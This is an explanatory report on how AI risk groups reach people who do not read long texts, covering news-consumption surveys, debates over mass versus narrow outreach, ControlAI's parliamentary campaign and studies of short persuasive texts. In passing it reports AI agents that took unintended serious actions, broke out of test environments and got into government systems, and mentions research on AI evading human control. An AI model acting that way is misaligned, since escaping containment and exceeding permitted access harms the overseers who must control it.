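# Reaching people who do not read long texts about AI risk: channels, costs and results

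## Background: why AI risk groups now seek people who do not read long texts

AI risk outreach means telling people outside the field that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm, and asking some of them to help prevent it. Companies are building systems meant to match and then surpass people at most mental work. Nobody yet has a dependable way to keep such systems under human control, and one that escaped could do damage on any scale up to human extinction. Writers use the term "existential risk" when they mean only extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

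Experts disagree about how seriously to take AI risk. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The groups that do the outreach expect the speed of AI development to make the public more willing to believe them. But their fullest arguments are in essays, papers and books that few adults will ever read. These groups are therefore interested in the low-engagement audience, meaning people who will give a subject seconds or minutes but will not read a long text on it. Reaching them takes a different channel, or way of delivering the message, such as a short article, a YouTube explainer, a TikTok clip or an advertisement.

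### How adults get news, and how much they read

In 2026 social media and video networks became, for the first time, the most widely used source of news across the 48 markets that the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts their use at 54% of respondents, against 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. They took the lead mostly because television and news sites have each lost 12 or 13 percentage points since 2020, while their own share changed little. Video has grown, and 77% of respondents now watch news video online in a given week. Almost half (46%) get some news from creators, people who make videos or posts for an online following, though only 3% rely on creators alone. The survey runs online, so it somewhat overstates online habits.

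The pattern is similar in the United States. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026), from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that 59% of adults get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 22% get news from printed newspapers and magazines that often. Pew's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* ranks Facebook first, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, then YouTube (34%), Instagram (23%) and TikTok (20%).

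Many Americans still prefer to read the news. When Pew asked Americans in August 2025 how they prefer to get news, 44% chose watching, 37% reading and 19% listening, almost the same split as in 2018. Pew Research Center's *More Americans prefer to watch the news than read or listen* also reports an age pattern that differs from the common view of young people. The table shows those preferences alongside Atske's figures for August 2026 on where each age group gets news at least sometimes.

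| Age | Prefer to watch news | Prefer to read it | Get news from social media | Get news from television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 45% | 75% | 46% |
| 30–49 | 36% | 41% | 69% | 53% |
| 50–64 | 51% | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| 65+ | 57% | 28% | 37% | 84% |

Of those who prefer to watch the news, 62% prefer to watch it on TV. Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to choose text, and most of them also get news from social media. Campaigners who make only vertical video because they think young people don't read are therefore wrong about their audience.

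Whether Americans are giving up longer reading depends on the measure used. *Americans still opt for print books over digital or audio versions* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults read all or part of at least one book in the past year, a share that has barely changed since 2011. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) uses time-use interviews in which 236,270 people between 2003 and 2023 each recounted everything they had done in one 24-hour period. The share who read for pleasure that day, including magazines, newspapers, e-readers and audiobooks, fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023.

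Both results can be true. Someone who reads half a novel on holiday counts in Pew's figure but will rarely appear as a reader in a one-day diary. For outreach, the diary is probably the better guide, because it records an ordinary day and does not depend on people remembering a whole year or admitting that they read little. Those who still read for pleasure spend longer at it, averaging an hour and 37 minutes on the diary day in 2023, compared with an hour and 23 minutes in 2003. Long texts still have committed readers, but this group is shrinking and unusually educated. People with postgraduate degrees were 2.79 times as likely to read on a given day as people who went no further than high school. Bone and colleagues allow that some reading may have moved to news sites and forums, where a question about reading for pleasure could miss it.

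### Busy, watching or uninterested

The surveys do not group people by why they don't read long texts. Campaigners need to know the reason because the remedy depends on it.

Some people would like to follow the subject but don't have the time. Their number is unknown, but email newsletters give some indication. In the US, 34% of adults get news from them at least sometimes. Many subscribers leave most of their newsletters unread, according to Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet*. These people presumably had some interest when they signed up, and a shorter text may be all they need. Lack of time is relative, though, since the Reuters Institute puts daily smartphone use at four to five hours.

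Others have time to read but prefer video or audio. When it comes to news, 63% of American adults prefer to watch or listen. Someone who would never start a 40-page essay may still sit through a two-hour podcast.

People who are not interested are the hardest to reach, and their number is growing. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, the share who call themselves very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. The share of casual users, who typically look at news once a week and have little or no interest in it, rose from 16% to 25%, and 42% of respondents sometimes or often avoid the news on purpose. In the United States, the share of adults who follow the news all or most of the time fell from 51% in 2016 to 36% in 2025, according to Pew figures reproduced by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Shortening an article does not help reach people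 who would never click on it. However, most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only while online for some other reason, so a message can reach people who did not look for it. Low interest in news also does not reliably indicate low interest in AI, which affects people's jobs and children whether or not they follow the news.

### From private briefings to public feeds

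For years the field did not much want a mass audience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article on the movement's politics, describes a conversation held through long blog posts and closed-door meetings among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. Explaining the subject to ordinary people looked like a poor use of time because they were not drafting policy. People in the field also feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology they were worried about. That fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. The Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors likewise focused on elite institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars urging them to take existential risk seriously.

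Two public appeals drew heavy press coverage before 2025. The Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, published an open letter calling for a pause in development. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used search data to check what the public did next. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

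AI risk groups changed their choice of channel in 2025 and 2026. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had spent over a decade on newsletters, articles and what its own staff call "many extremely lengthy podcasts", started a YouTube channel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, turned to public outreach. Its president, Nate Soares, toured with a co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and spoke at a street protest. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, concluded that there were now plenty of studies of how AI can evade human control but few people who could explain them. Opponents had also organised through Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, which has reported raising more than $75 million. Some people in the field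 still think a popular movement is unwise.

Roughly four kinds of people and groups now do this work. Campaign groups, such as ControlAI in Britain and the activist group PauseAI, want political results. Research institutes such as Palisade want the public to understand their findings. Funders pay others to make material, and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns, had backed 30 such projects by April 2026. Independent creators range from Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, to science presenters who cover the subject in a single sponsored episode. Creators who take part do not necessarily agree with the message. Hank Green, who made one such episode, told the Post that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

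### What a piece of outreach is for

Outreach can introduce the subject to people who barely know it, prompt them to act, or inform people who already work on it. The 80,000 Hours channel has elements of all three. Its first video dramatised *AI 2027*, a written scenario of rapid AI progress that might end in human extinction. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, by Chana and Floyd, the channel's makers list three ideas they wanted to introduce to viewers: that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is plausible, that it may come soon, and that things are not on track to go well. They also promised material on what viewers could do about it, and they announced the channel on a forum whose members include many people already working on AI risk. One commenter there had read the scenario and found the video more moving than the text, which suggests that such a video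 may affect specialists' feelings more than it informs them.

Each purpose calls for a different test, and a high view count is not evidence that any of them has been met. An introduction works if viewers learn something or form a new belief. A prompt works if people act, and a briefing for insiders works if they do their jobs differently.

The terms for judging outreach come from marketing. Suppose a public swimming pool puts up a poster at a bus stop to recruit adults for its beginners' course. A thousand people pass it, 200 read it, 20 ring the number at the bottom and eight enrol. That sequence, from first hearing of something to acting on it, with people dropping out at each step, is a *funnel*. The *call to action* is the specific request made to the audience, here to ring the number. The *conversion rate* is the share of readers who act on that request, here 20 out of 200, or 10%.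 If five of the eight would have enrolled anyway, the poster's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is three enrolments.

In AI outreach those five are hard to spot, because public attention also shifts for reasons unrelated to outreach. A group that happened to release a video in late August 2025 would have seen searches for "AI regulation" jump that week and could easily have credited its video.

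### How worried the public already is

Unease about AI is already common. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries a median of 34% of adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 16% are more excited than concerned. In the United States, about half are more concerned. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on responses from more than 10,000 Americans, 49% expect AI to have a negative effect on the world and 18% expect a positive one.

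Most of this worry is about harms short of extinction. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked Americans about 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out well ahead of the rest. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 64% of respondents in a 2026 survey by the AI company Anthropic feared job losses. Futurion (2026) found that Swedes are most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, in a survey with the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety.

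The worry is also shallow, in that people rarely name AI as their top concern. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Opinion may also change. Staff at the magazine The Argument, discussing a poll of American voters, described views on AI as forming "in real time".

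Where extinction ranks among the public's concerns about AI depends heavily on the question asked. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll that Longterm Wiki summarises, 43% of Americans said they were worried when asked about it directly. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% across various polls, including Seismic's own. That is level with concern about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and slightly above concern about jobs (57%). Yet the Inquirer and Transformer both report Seismic's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

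The two are compatible because a ranking only compares messages with each other. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. Someone who finds extinction frightening can still pick the message about jobs every time, so last place is weak evidence of how many people are afraid. It is better evidence of which message is likely to get people to sign a petition, though it still rests on choices in a survey, with only three messages per theme. Transformer's claim that existential risk comes last in every demographic group also goes further than the detailed results. Most groups put it last or second to last, but 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of six.

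## Choosing an audience: specialists or the wider public

A group has to decide whom it needs to influence before it chooses a channel. The table lists four routes to influence, the audience for each, and how much that audience has to understand.

| Route | Audience | What the audience must understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiting skilled workers | People who could do research or policy work | The full argument, including its weak points |
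| Informing officials | Legislators, ministers and their staff | The main claim, which credible people make it, and what an official can do |
| Building voter pressure | Enough constituents for a politician to notice | What they want done and whom to ask |
| Shifting what is normal to say | Journalists, politicians' colleagues and the general public | That serious people hold the view |

Recruitment needs the fewest people but requires the most from each. Anyone who spends years on a technical problem will eventually have to read long texts. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, have already risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's. A video that brings MATS another thousand applicants may add little unless they have skills the programme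 lacks.

An official can learn enough about AI risk in one meeting to act on it, and a voter needs to know even less. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament (MPs), which they could do without understanding climate modelling. 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, recount the campaign in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026).

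The "Overton window" is the range of positions a politician can take without looking extreme. People can widen it without explaining much. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should be able to agree on prohibiting superintelligence. Other politicians can now cite him whether or not they have followed his reasoning.

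People who do not read long texts therefore matter most for creating voter pressure and for shaping what is normal to say about AI risk. They matter much less for recruitment. Officials are few enough to approach individually.

### The case for a narrow audience

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, debated mass outreach well before AI risk groups took it up. Kerry Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become sceptical of the mass media. Fidelity is how much of a message survives being passed on. It depends on how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback it allows, and whether people in that setting are willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long personal conversation does well.

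Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its supporters had worked out the idea, with many conditions, in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, but newspaper readers got "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan uses a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt to explain how such simplification could do lasting harm. The model separates how much people know about a set of ideas from how favourably they feel towards them. On this model, publicity that spreads knowledge without goodwill can win some supporters quickly but reduce the number who might ever join.

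Vaughan cites only a handful of headlines and did not measure whether readers who got the wrong idea kept it. Accuracy also matters more for some requests than for others. Readers who were urged to earn to give were choosing a career, so someone who wasn't told about an important condition could lose years. A voter who wants the government to regulate the most powerful AI systems can miss most of the argument and still send a useful letter.

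In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht worries more about what happens once people organise than about what individuals misunderstand. People join a movement for its general ideas and its specific demands, and they judge it by progress on the demands. If the leaders change a demand, members feel betrayed and the movement may split. But AI policy demands need to be able to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk.

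Leicht expects such a movement to drift away from existential risk. To grow, it would have to attract people whose main worry is jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general, and those causes would gradually take over because they are easier to campaign on. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises a similar doubt about how much striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence have in common.

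Leicht also thinks a failed movement would leave the field worse off than no movement, because the field could lose the public support and expert credibility it already has. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strip out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht says they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If AI safety funders had visibly organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Politicians care about 5,000 angry callers because they see the calls as a sign that many more people are angry, and they will stop caring if they learn that someone recruited the callers.

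Experts risk losing credibility through guilt by association. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, provided people can tell them apart. In AI safety, the same donors may well fund both, so opponents could blame researchers and policy staff for a protest group's worst behavior. This has already happened on a small scale, when the Center for AI Safety dismissed its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks because of inflammatory remarks on a podcast.

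Leicht accepts some public campaigning, but he prefers it to come from narrow groups that speak for a real constituency on an issue that concerns it directly. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions could do the same on jobs, and artists on copyright.

The moratorium vote only partly supports Leicht. It shows that politicians respond to opposition they believe is genuine, but also that broad, loosely informed opposition can defeat a proposal in Congress. PauseAI also took part without discrediting the result. Leicht attributes this to its contribution being tiny compared with that of Steve Bannon's populist right.

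### The case for a wide audience

Some AI safety specialists think their field has communicated too little with outsiders. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews included a question about the field's mistakes. Nine experts said the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, eight said it was too insular, and six said it communicated badly with the wider world. Three said it had underestimated public support and policy as ways to reduce risk. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other 14 did not necessarily disagree, and the sample was not representative.

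The critics did not agree on a remedy either. Four of the 17 said some campaigns push views that are too extreme or strange. David Krueger, an AI professor, thought the field was too timid about saying that AI might take over. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted the field to earn legitimacy by informing the public openly. When outsiders see a small group raising money and gaining influence inside companies and governments, they cannot easily tell whether it means well or is seeking power.

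Alex McCoy, who runs work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, makes a more political case. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the law. Safety groups cannot match the industry's money, McCoy argues, so they need allies with power of their own. Those allies will mostly be people AI already affects, because they will fight hardest, and they will mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls these concerns symptoms of the unchecked power of a small set of investors and executives, which people worried about existential risk also want to change.

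Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to Torchbearer members. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but a group without that access has more reason to look for support elsewhere.

McCoy's comparison does not fully answer Leicht, because a law can address a symptom without addressing its cause, and residents who block a data centre may send it to another town. McCoy's best reply is that staying out of the coalition does not ensure that laws address existential risk either, since Congress can just as easily leave it out when nobody with votes is asking for it.

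Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, would start by talking to people about whatever already worries them. He gave Transformer the example of an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college for a job in construction. Sherman calls these subjects "side roads" to existential risk, and wants ordinary people to raise them in their own communities instead of leaving it to outsiders with a different vocabulary. He thinks most people need convincing that they can do something about superintelligence, not that it is bad.

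Sherman's history is a small point in favour of mass media. He worked in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. The article reached someone whom no specialist programme would have looked for, but a single case doesn't show how often that happens.

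Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, also wants a wide audience but rejects indirect approaches. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, divides outreach into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. He thinks most organisations have wrongly treated persuasion as the hard part, and so have worried about looking respectable and avoided the word "extinction". In his experience persuasion is the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive. The obstacle is that most voters and politicians have never heard the argument.

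Alfour's view is not necessarily contradicted by polls in which many Americans say they are worried about extinction. The poll question supplies the idea, and someone can agree that it is worrying without ever having met the argument for it. The low search figures for "AI extinction" fit his view better, but they stayed low after the public appeals of 2023, so many people who heard the claim apparently did not care enough to look into it. A commenter on Alfour's post made a similar point about politics, saying that many important people seemed to have read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and little had changed.

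### ControlAI and the British parliament

Alfour's main evidence comes from work with lawmakers. ControlAI began emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff ask for a meeting, describe the risk of extinction plainly, and ask the politician to sign a public statement. The statement cites scientists and company heads who call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff then ask supporters to do more, such as speak in a debate.

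By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% went on to sign. About three staff did this work. ControlAI (2026) also reports that by March it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works.

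The Torchbearer members compared ControlAI's record with those of eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. They disclose their ties to ControlAI, and their comparison is somewhat generous to it. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 supporters a year, all of them at Westminster. ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year, but only about 70 a year at Westminster. That is still faster than Zero Hour, and on a much less familiar subject. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI did in 16 months, but it began with wealthy backers, a friendly press and 61% public support.

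Signing a statement also does much less than passing a law. When ControlAI had 112 supporters, a commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 MPs among them. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found only one, Ben Lake, who had spoken about superintelligence. The campaign had also prompted two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, but the Lords debates several subjects every working day. In one of the two debates, the government replied that people were still debating whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

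In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, put forward an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower security measures.

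On 19 November, Lake led what Davies describes as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). By the end of the month, Burnham was calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

ControlAI may not deserve all the credit for this, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told parliament about these incidents in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the day before Sobel introduced the bill. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British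 safeguards, also cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Those events would have alarmed politicians without any campaign. ControlAI's counterfactual effect is clearest before the summer, in the signatures, the Lords debates and the March amendment. After that, its main contribution was probably that a draft law and well-informed MPs were ready.

The British results also support mass outreach less than Alfour's argument suggests. They came mostly from private meetings, which resemble the long conversations that Vaughan ranks highest for fidelity. Subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent British politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the Torchbearer members estimate that these produced only five to ten of the 125 supporters. ControlAI has shown that officials will listen to a blunt message about extinction, but it has not yet shown that reaching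 millions of voters makes officials act on it.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether vague public support changes the law. McCoy thinks politicians respond to numbers, while Leicht thinks they can satisfy a general demand for "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about existential risk. British climate campaigns suggest that a specific request matters a great deal. The Big Ask campaigned for one particular law, which was passed. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters in 2023, but this led to only 10,315 emails to candidates.

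How ControlAI's signatories vote on a binding measure with a real chance of passing will be a better test than the fate of Sobel's bill, since most such bills fail whatever the public thinks. Another test is whether MPs who received many letters vote differently from similar MPs who received few. If a law passes that covers children and jobs but not loss of control, Leicht will have been right about what a broad coalition delivers. Astroturfing needs a separate test, such as asking legislators' staff to weigh the same letters with and without being told that a campaign group prompted them.

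People also disagree about whether campaigners can correct a simplified message later. Researchers could test this by offering something longer to people who first learned about AI risk from a short clip, then comparing their understanding months later with that of people who started with the long version. If the two groups understood the risk equally well, the fidelity argument would be much weaker.

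A movement is harder to correct than a person. ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes before it turned to superintelligence, and it survived the change in demands. But its staff run it, and it has no large membership that could feel betrayed. PauseAI would be a better test of Leicht's prediction if it ever had to give up the demand in its name.

The choice of audience also depends on how much time is left. The Big Ask took three and a half years, with well over a hundred staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, on a problem the public already recognised. If dangerous systems could arrive sooner than that, officials look like the better audience, because some of them can act at once. A short deadline also weakens part of Leicht's case, since a movement stuck with one demand does less harm if there is only time for one law. If there are decades left, a damaged reputation or a badly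 chosen demand would do more harm.

The best evidence on timing will come from the AI companies' own research. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, according to the transcript Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute said that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It called how far the process will go "highly uncertain".

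## Short articles and other short texts

A page of text suits both officials and voters because readers can choose how much of it to read. Someone with thirty seconds can skim it, a journalist can quote a sentence, and people can find it through a search engine years later. Text is also cheap to translate, and online its author can correct a mistake in minutes, whereas correcting a video means editing and uploading it again.

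Being easy to find online is worth less than it was. The newsletter Big Technology describes a history website that is losing visitors and advertising income as Google and chatbots answer questions with material from its articles. A campaign group has little advertising income to lose, and readers may still get its argument from an AI answer, but the group cannot choose how the argument is worded.

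Writers on AI risk often call a text short when outsiders would not. One AI safety supporter received nine emails on the subject in a week, averaging 2,699 words, or about ten pages each. Reading all nine would take more than an hour and a half, and one strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The recipient thought the content was outstanding, but also wanted single lines or figures, without caveats or justification, for people with only a few minutes.

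AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site started by the YouTube presenter Rob Miles, has two introductions for busy members of the public. The shorter one takes 16 minutes to read, according to the site's *Community Feedback Request*. The longer one consists of 14 articles of three to five minutes each. Someone who is busy but interested might finish the shorter introduction. For a low-engagement audience, a single article from the longer one is probably a better choice, since the team meant each article to work on its own.

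### Claim, evidence, objection, link

A writer with 200 words has room for one argument about AI risk. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists arguments that range from AI systems with harmful goals to AI that speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a study that showed Americans one argument each and asked them, before and after, how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered. Afterwards, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. Arguments about people misusing AI, or about events moving too fast, did better than arguments about AI systems with goals of their own.

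AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". The poll included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it did little to raise their estimates. This result suggests caution about all such tests, and that asking readers whether a text is compelling is a poor way to choose between drafts.

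A pilot study by Noah Wilson has a similar weakness. Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts, each of which took about three minutes to read, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. The study had no control group, and 20 of the 100 participants were friends and family. A story about gradual loss of control scored highest, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance.

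Most of the remaining words in a short text should go to evidence. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Halving the length of its replies did not noticeably weaken the effect, but telling it to persuade without facts or reasoning did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on British politics with 76,977 people. A chatbot told to supply information was 27% more persuasive than one told to be as persuasive as possible, and it was also more persuasive than chatbots told to use stories or moral appeals. Neither study was about AI risk, but both suggest that a claim is less persuasive without justification. A single line with no justification may still get people to pay attention to a longer text.

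Facts need checking, though. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The choice of fact matters too. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. One reader suggested this was because the argument said experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while respondents' own estimates averaged 24%. People whose initial estimates were above 5% may have found the experts' figure reassuring.

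Mentioning objections can backfire. In the first round of its poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument without replies. Of 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk and seven raised them. When the group removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. A reader suggested printing a reply after each counterargument, which the group had not tried.

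Readers who commented on AISafety.info's introductions discussed where to put replies to objections. One pointed out that objections vary so widely that a text answering all of them would be too long to finish, while a text that misses someone's favourite objection will not persuade that person. The commenter suggested collapsible sections, which show more text when the reader clicks on a heading. Everyone can see that the text deals with the objection, and those who care can read the reply without leaving the page. Footnotes are less visible, so they suit details. A linked page interrupts the reading but makes sense for a reply that few people want. According to another comment, heavy use of collapsible sections would be too much for a general audience.

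Nobody in that discussion had figures on how many readers open a collapsed section. The AI Impacts result is a reason to collect them, because a closed heading such as "Couldn't we just switch it off?" shows everyone the objection but only shows the reply to those who click. That is close to the format that lowered people's estimates. Moving the objection and reply to a linked page avoids this, but loses readers who already had the objection in mind.

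Finally, writers have to choose where to send readers next. A social post has room for little more than a claim and a link, so the linked page has to cover the questions the claim raises. A newsletter such as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* gives the writer more chances to reach the same people, although subscribers leave many newsletters unread. There seem to be no public figures on how many people read AI safety newsletters.

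### One argument, cut twice

The first argument on the AI Impacts list has four steps. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. They will not work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals. AI will therefore control the future and direct it against human interests. AI Impacts adds three counterarguments, which appear in the table below. Here is the argument in just under 150 words:

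> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals without step-by-step human direction, and they want these systems to outdo people at almost all mental work. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system's goals are good for people. Developers train it until it behaves well in tests, but it may behave differently elsewhere. In 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government computer systems. A far more capable system might be impossible to stop. If its goals conflicted with ours, people could permanently lose control of the future and might not survive. This is not certain, because AI systems may turn out to have harmless goals and greater ability does not always bring greater power. But companies are going ahead before anyone can show that the danger is small. The link below leads to the main objections and replies to them.

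And in one sentence:

> AI companies are building systems that could become too powerful to control, and nobody knows how to make them safe.

| Premise or caveat | In 150 words | In one sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems will pursue goals of their own | Kept | Gone |
| People will not work out how to make those goals safe | Weaker: nobody knows how yet | Weaker, and no longer about goals |
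| Competence will give the systems power | Weaker: they might be impossible to stop | "Could become too powerful" |
| AI will control the future, against human interests | Becomes a possibility | Gone |
| Caveat: the goals may not be bad | Kept | Gone |
| Caveat: competence may not beat other kinds of power | Kept, without the reasoning | Gone |
| Caveat: the argument seems to apply to corporations too | Gone | Gone |

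The most important change in the first cut is that it replaces the full argument's prediction that people will fail to solve the problem of goals with the claim that they have not solved it so far. This claim is easier to defend, but it supports a warning rather than a prediction.

The second cut removes goals altogether, so readers have to guess why a powerful system would do harm. Newcomers often ask about this. When Wilson talked to friends and family about AI risk, they often replied that a machine has no desires, so it has no reason to turn on anyone. AISafety.info's five-sentence summary of its short introduction also leaves out goals. The one-sentence version should probably include a link to an explanation of why a powerful system would do harm.

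The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger claim by dropping the word "could". The recipient of the nine emails thought it was a great line and blamed the field for later weakening it with qualifications. Vaughan's worry about fidelity applies most strongly here, since many people will hear the title and never read the book.

### Opinion pieces in TIME and the Dutch press

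The best-known short text on AI risk is probably Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. He also wrote that if a country that had not agreed to the halt built a large cluster of AI chips, governments should be willing to destroy the data centre by air strike.

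jacquesthibs (2023) opened a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter put TIME's print readership at 1.6 million. That is the audience for the whole magazine, and no public figure shows how many people read the article. It did travel. It came up at a White House press briefing, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos began following Yudkowsky on Twitter. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, a commenter had received the link from a "very non-technical friend".

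Brockel Press (2023) reported that John Sherman, whom the article brought into the field, had started a podcast about human extinction by the end of that year. According to the Center for AI Safety, the podcast had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers within 18 months. Measuring the article's average effect per reader would miss most of this impact, because it depended on one reader who already knew how to make television.

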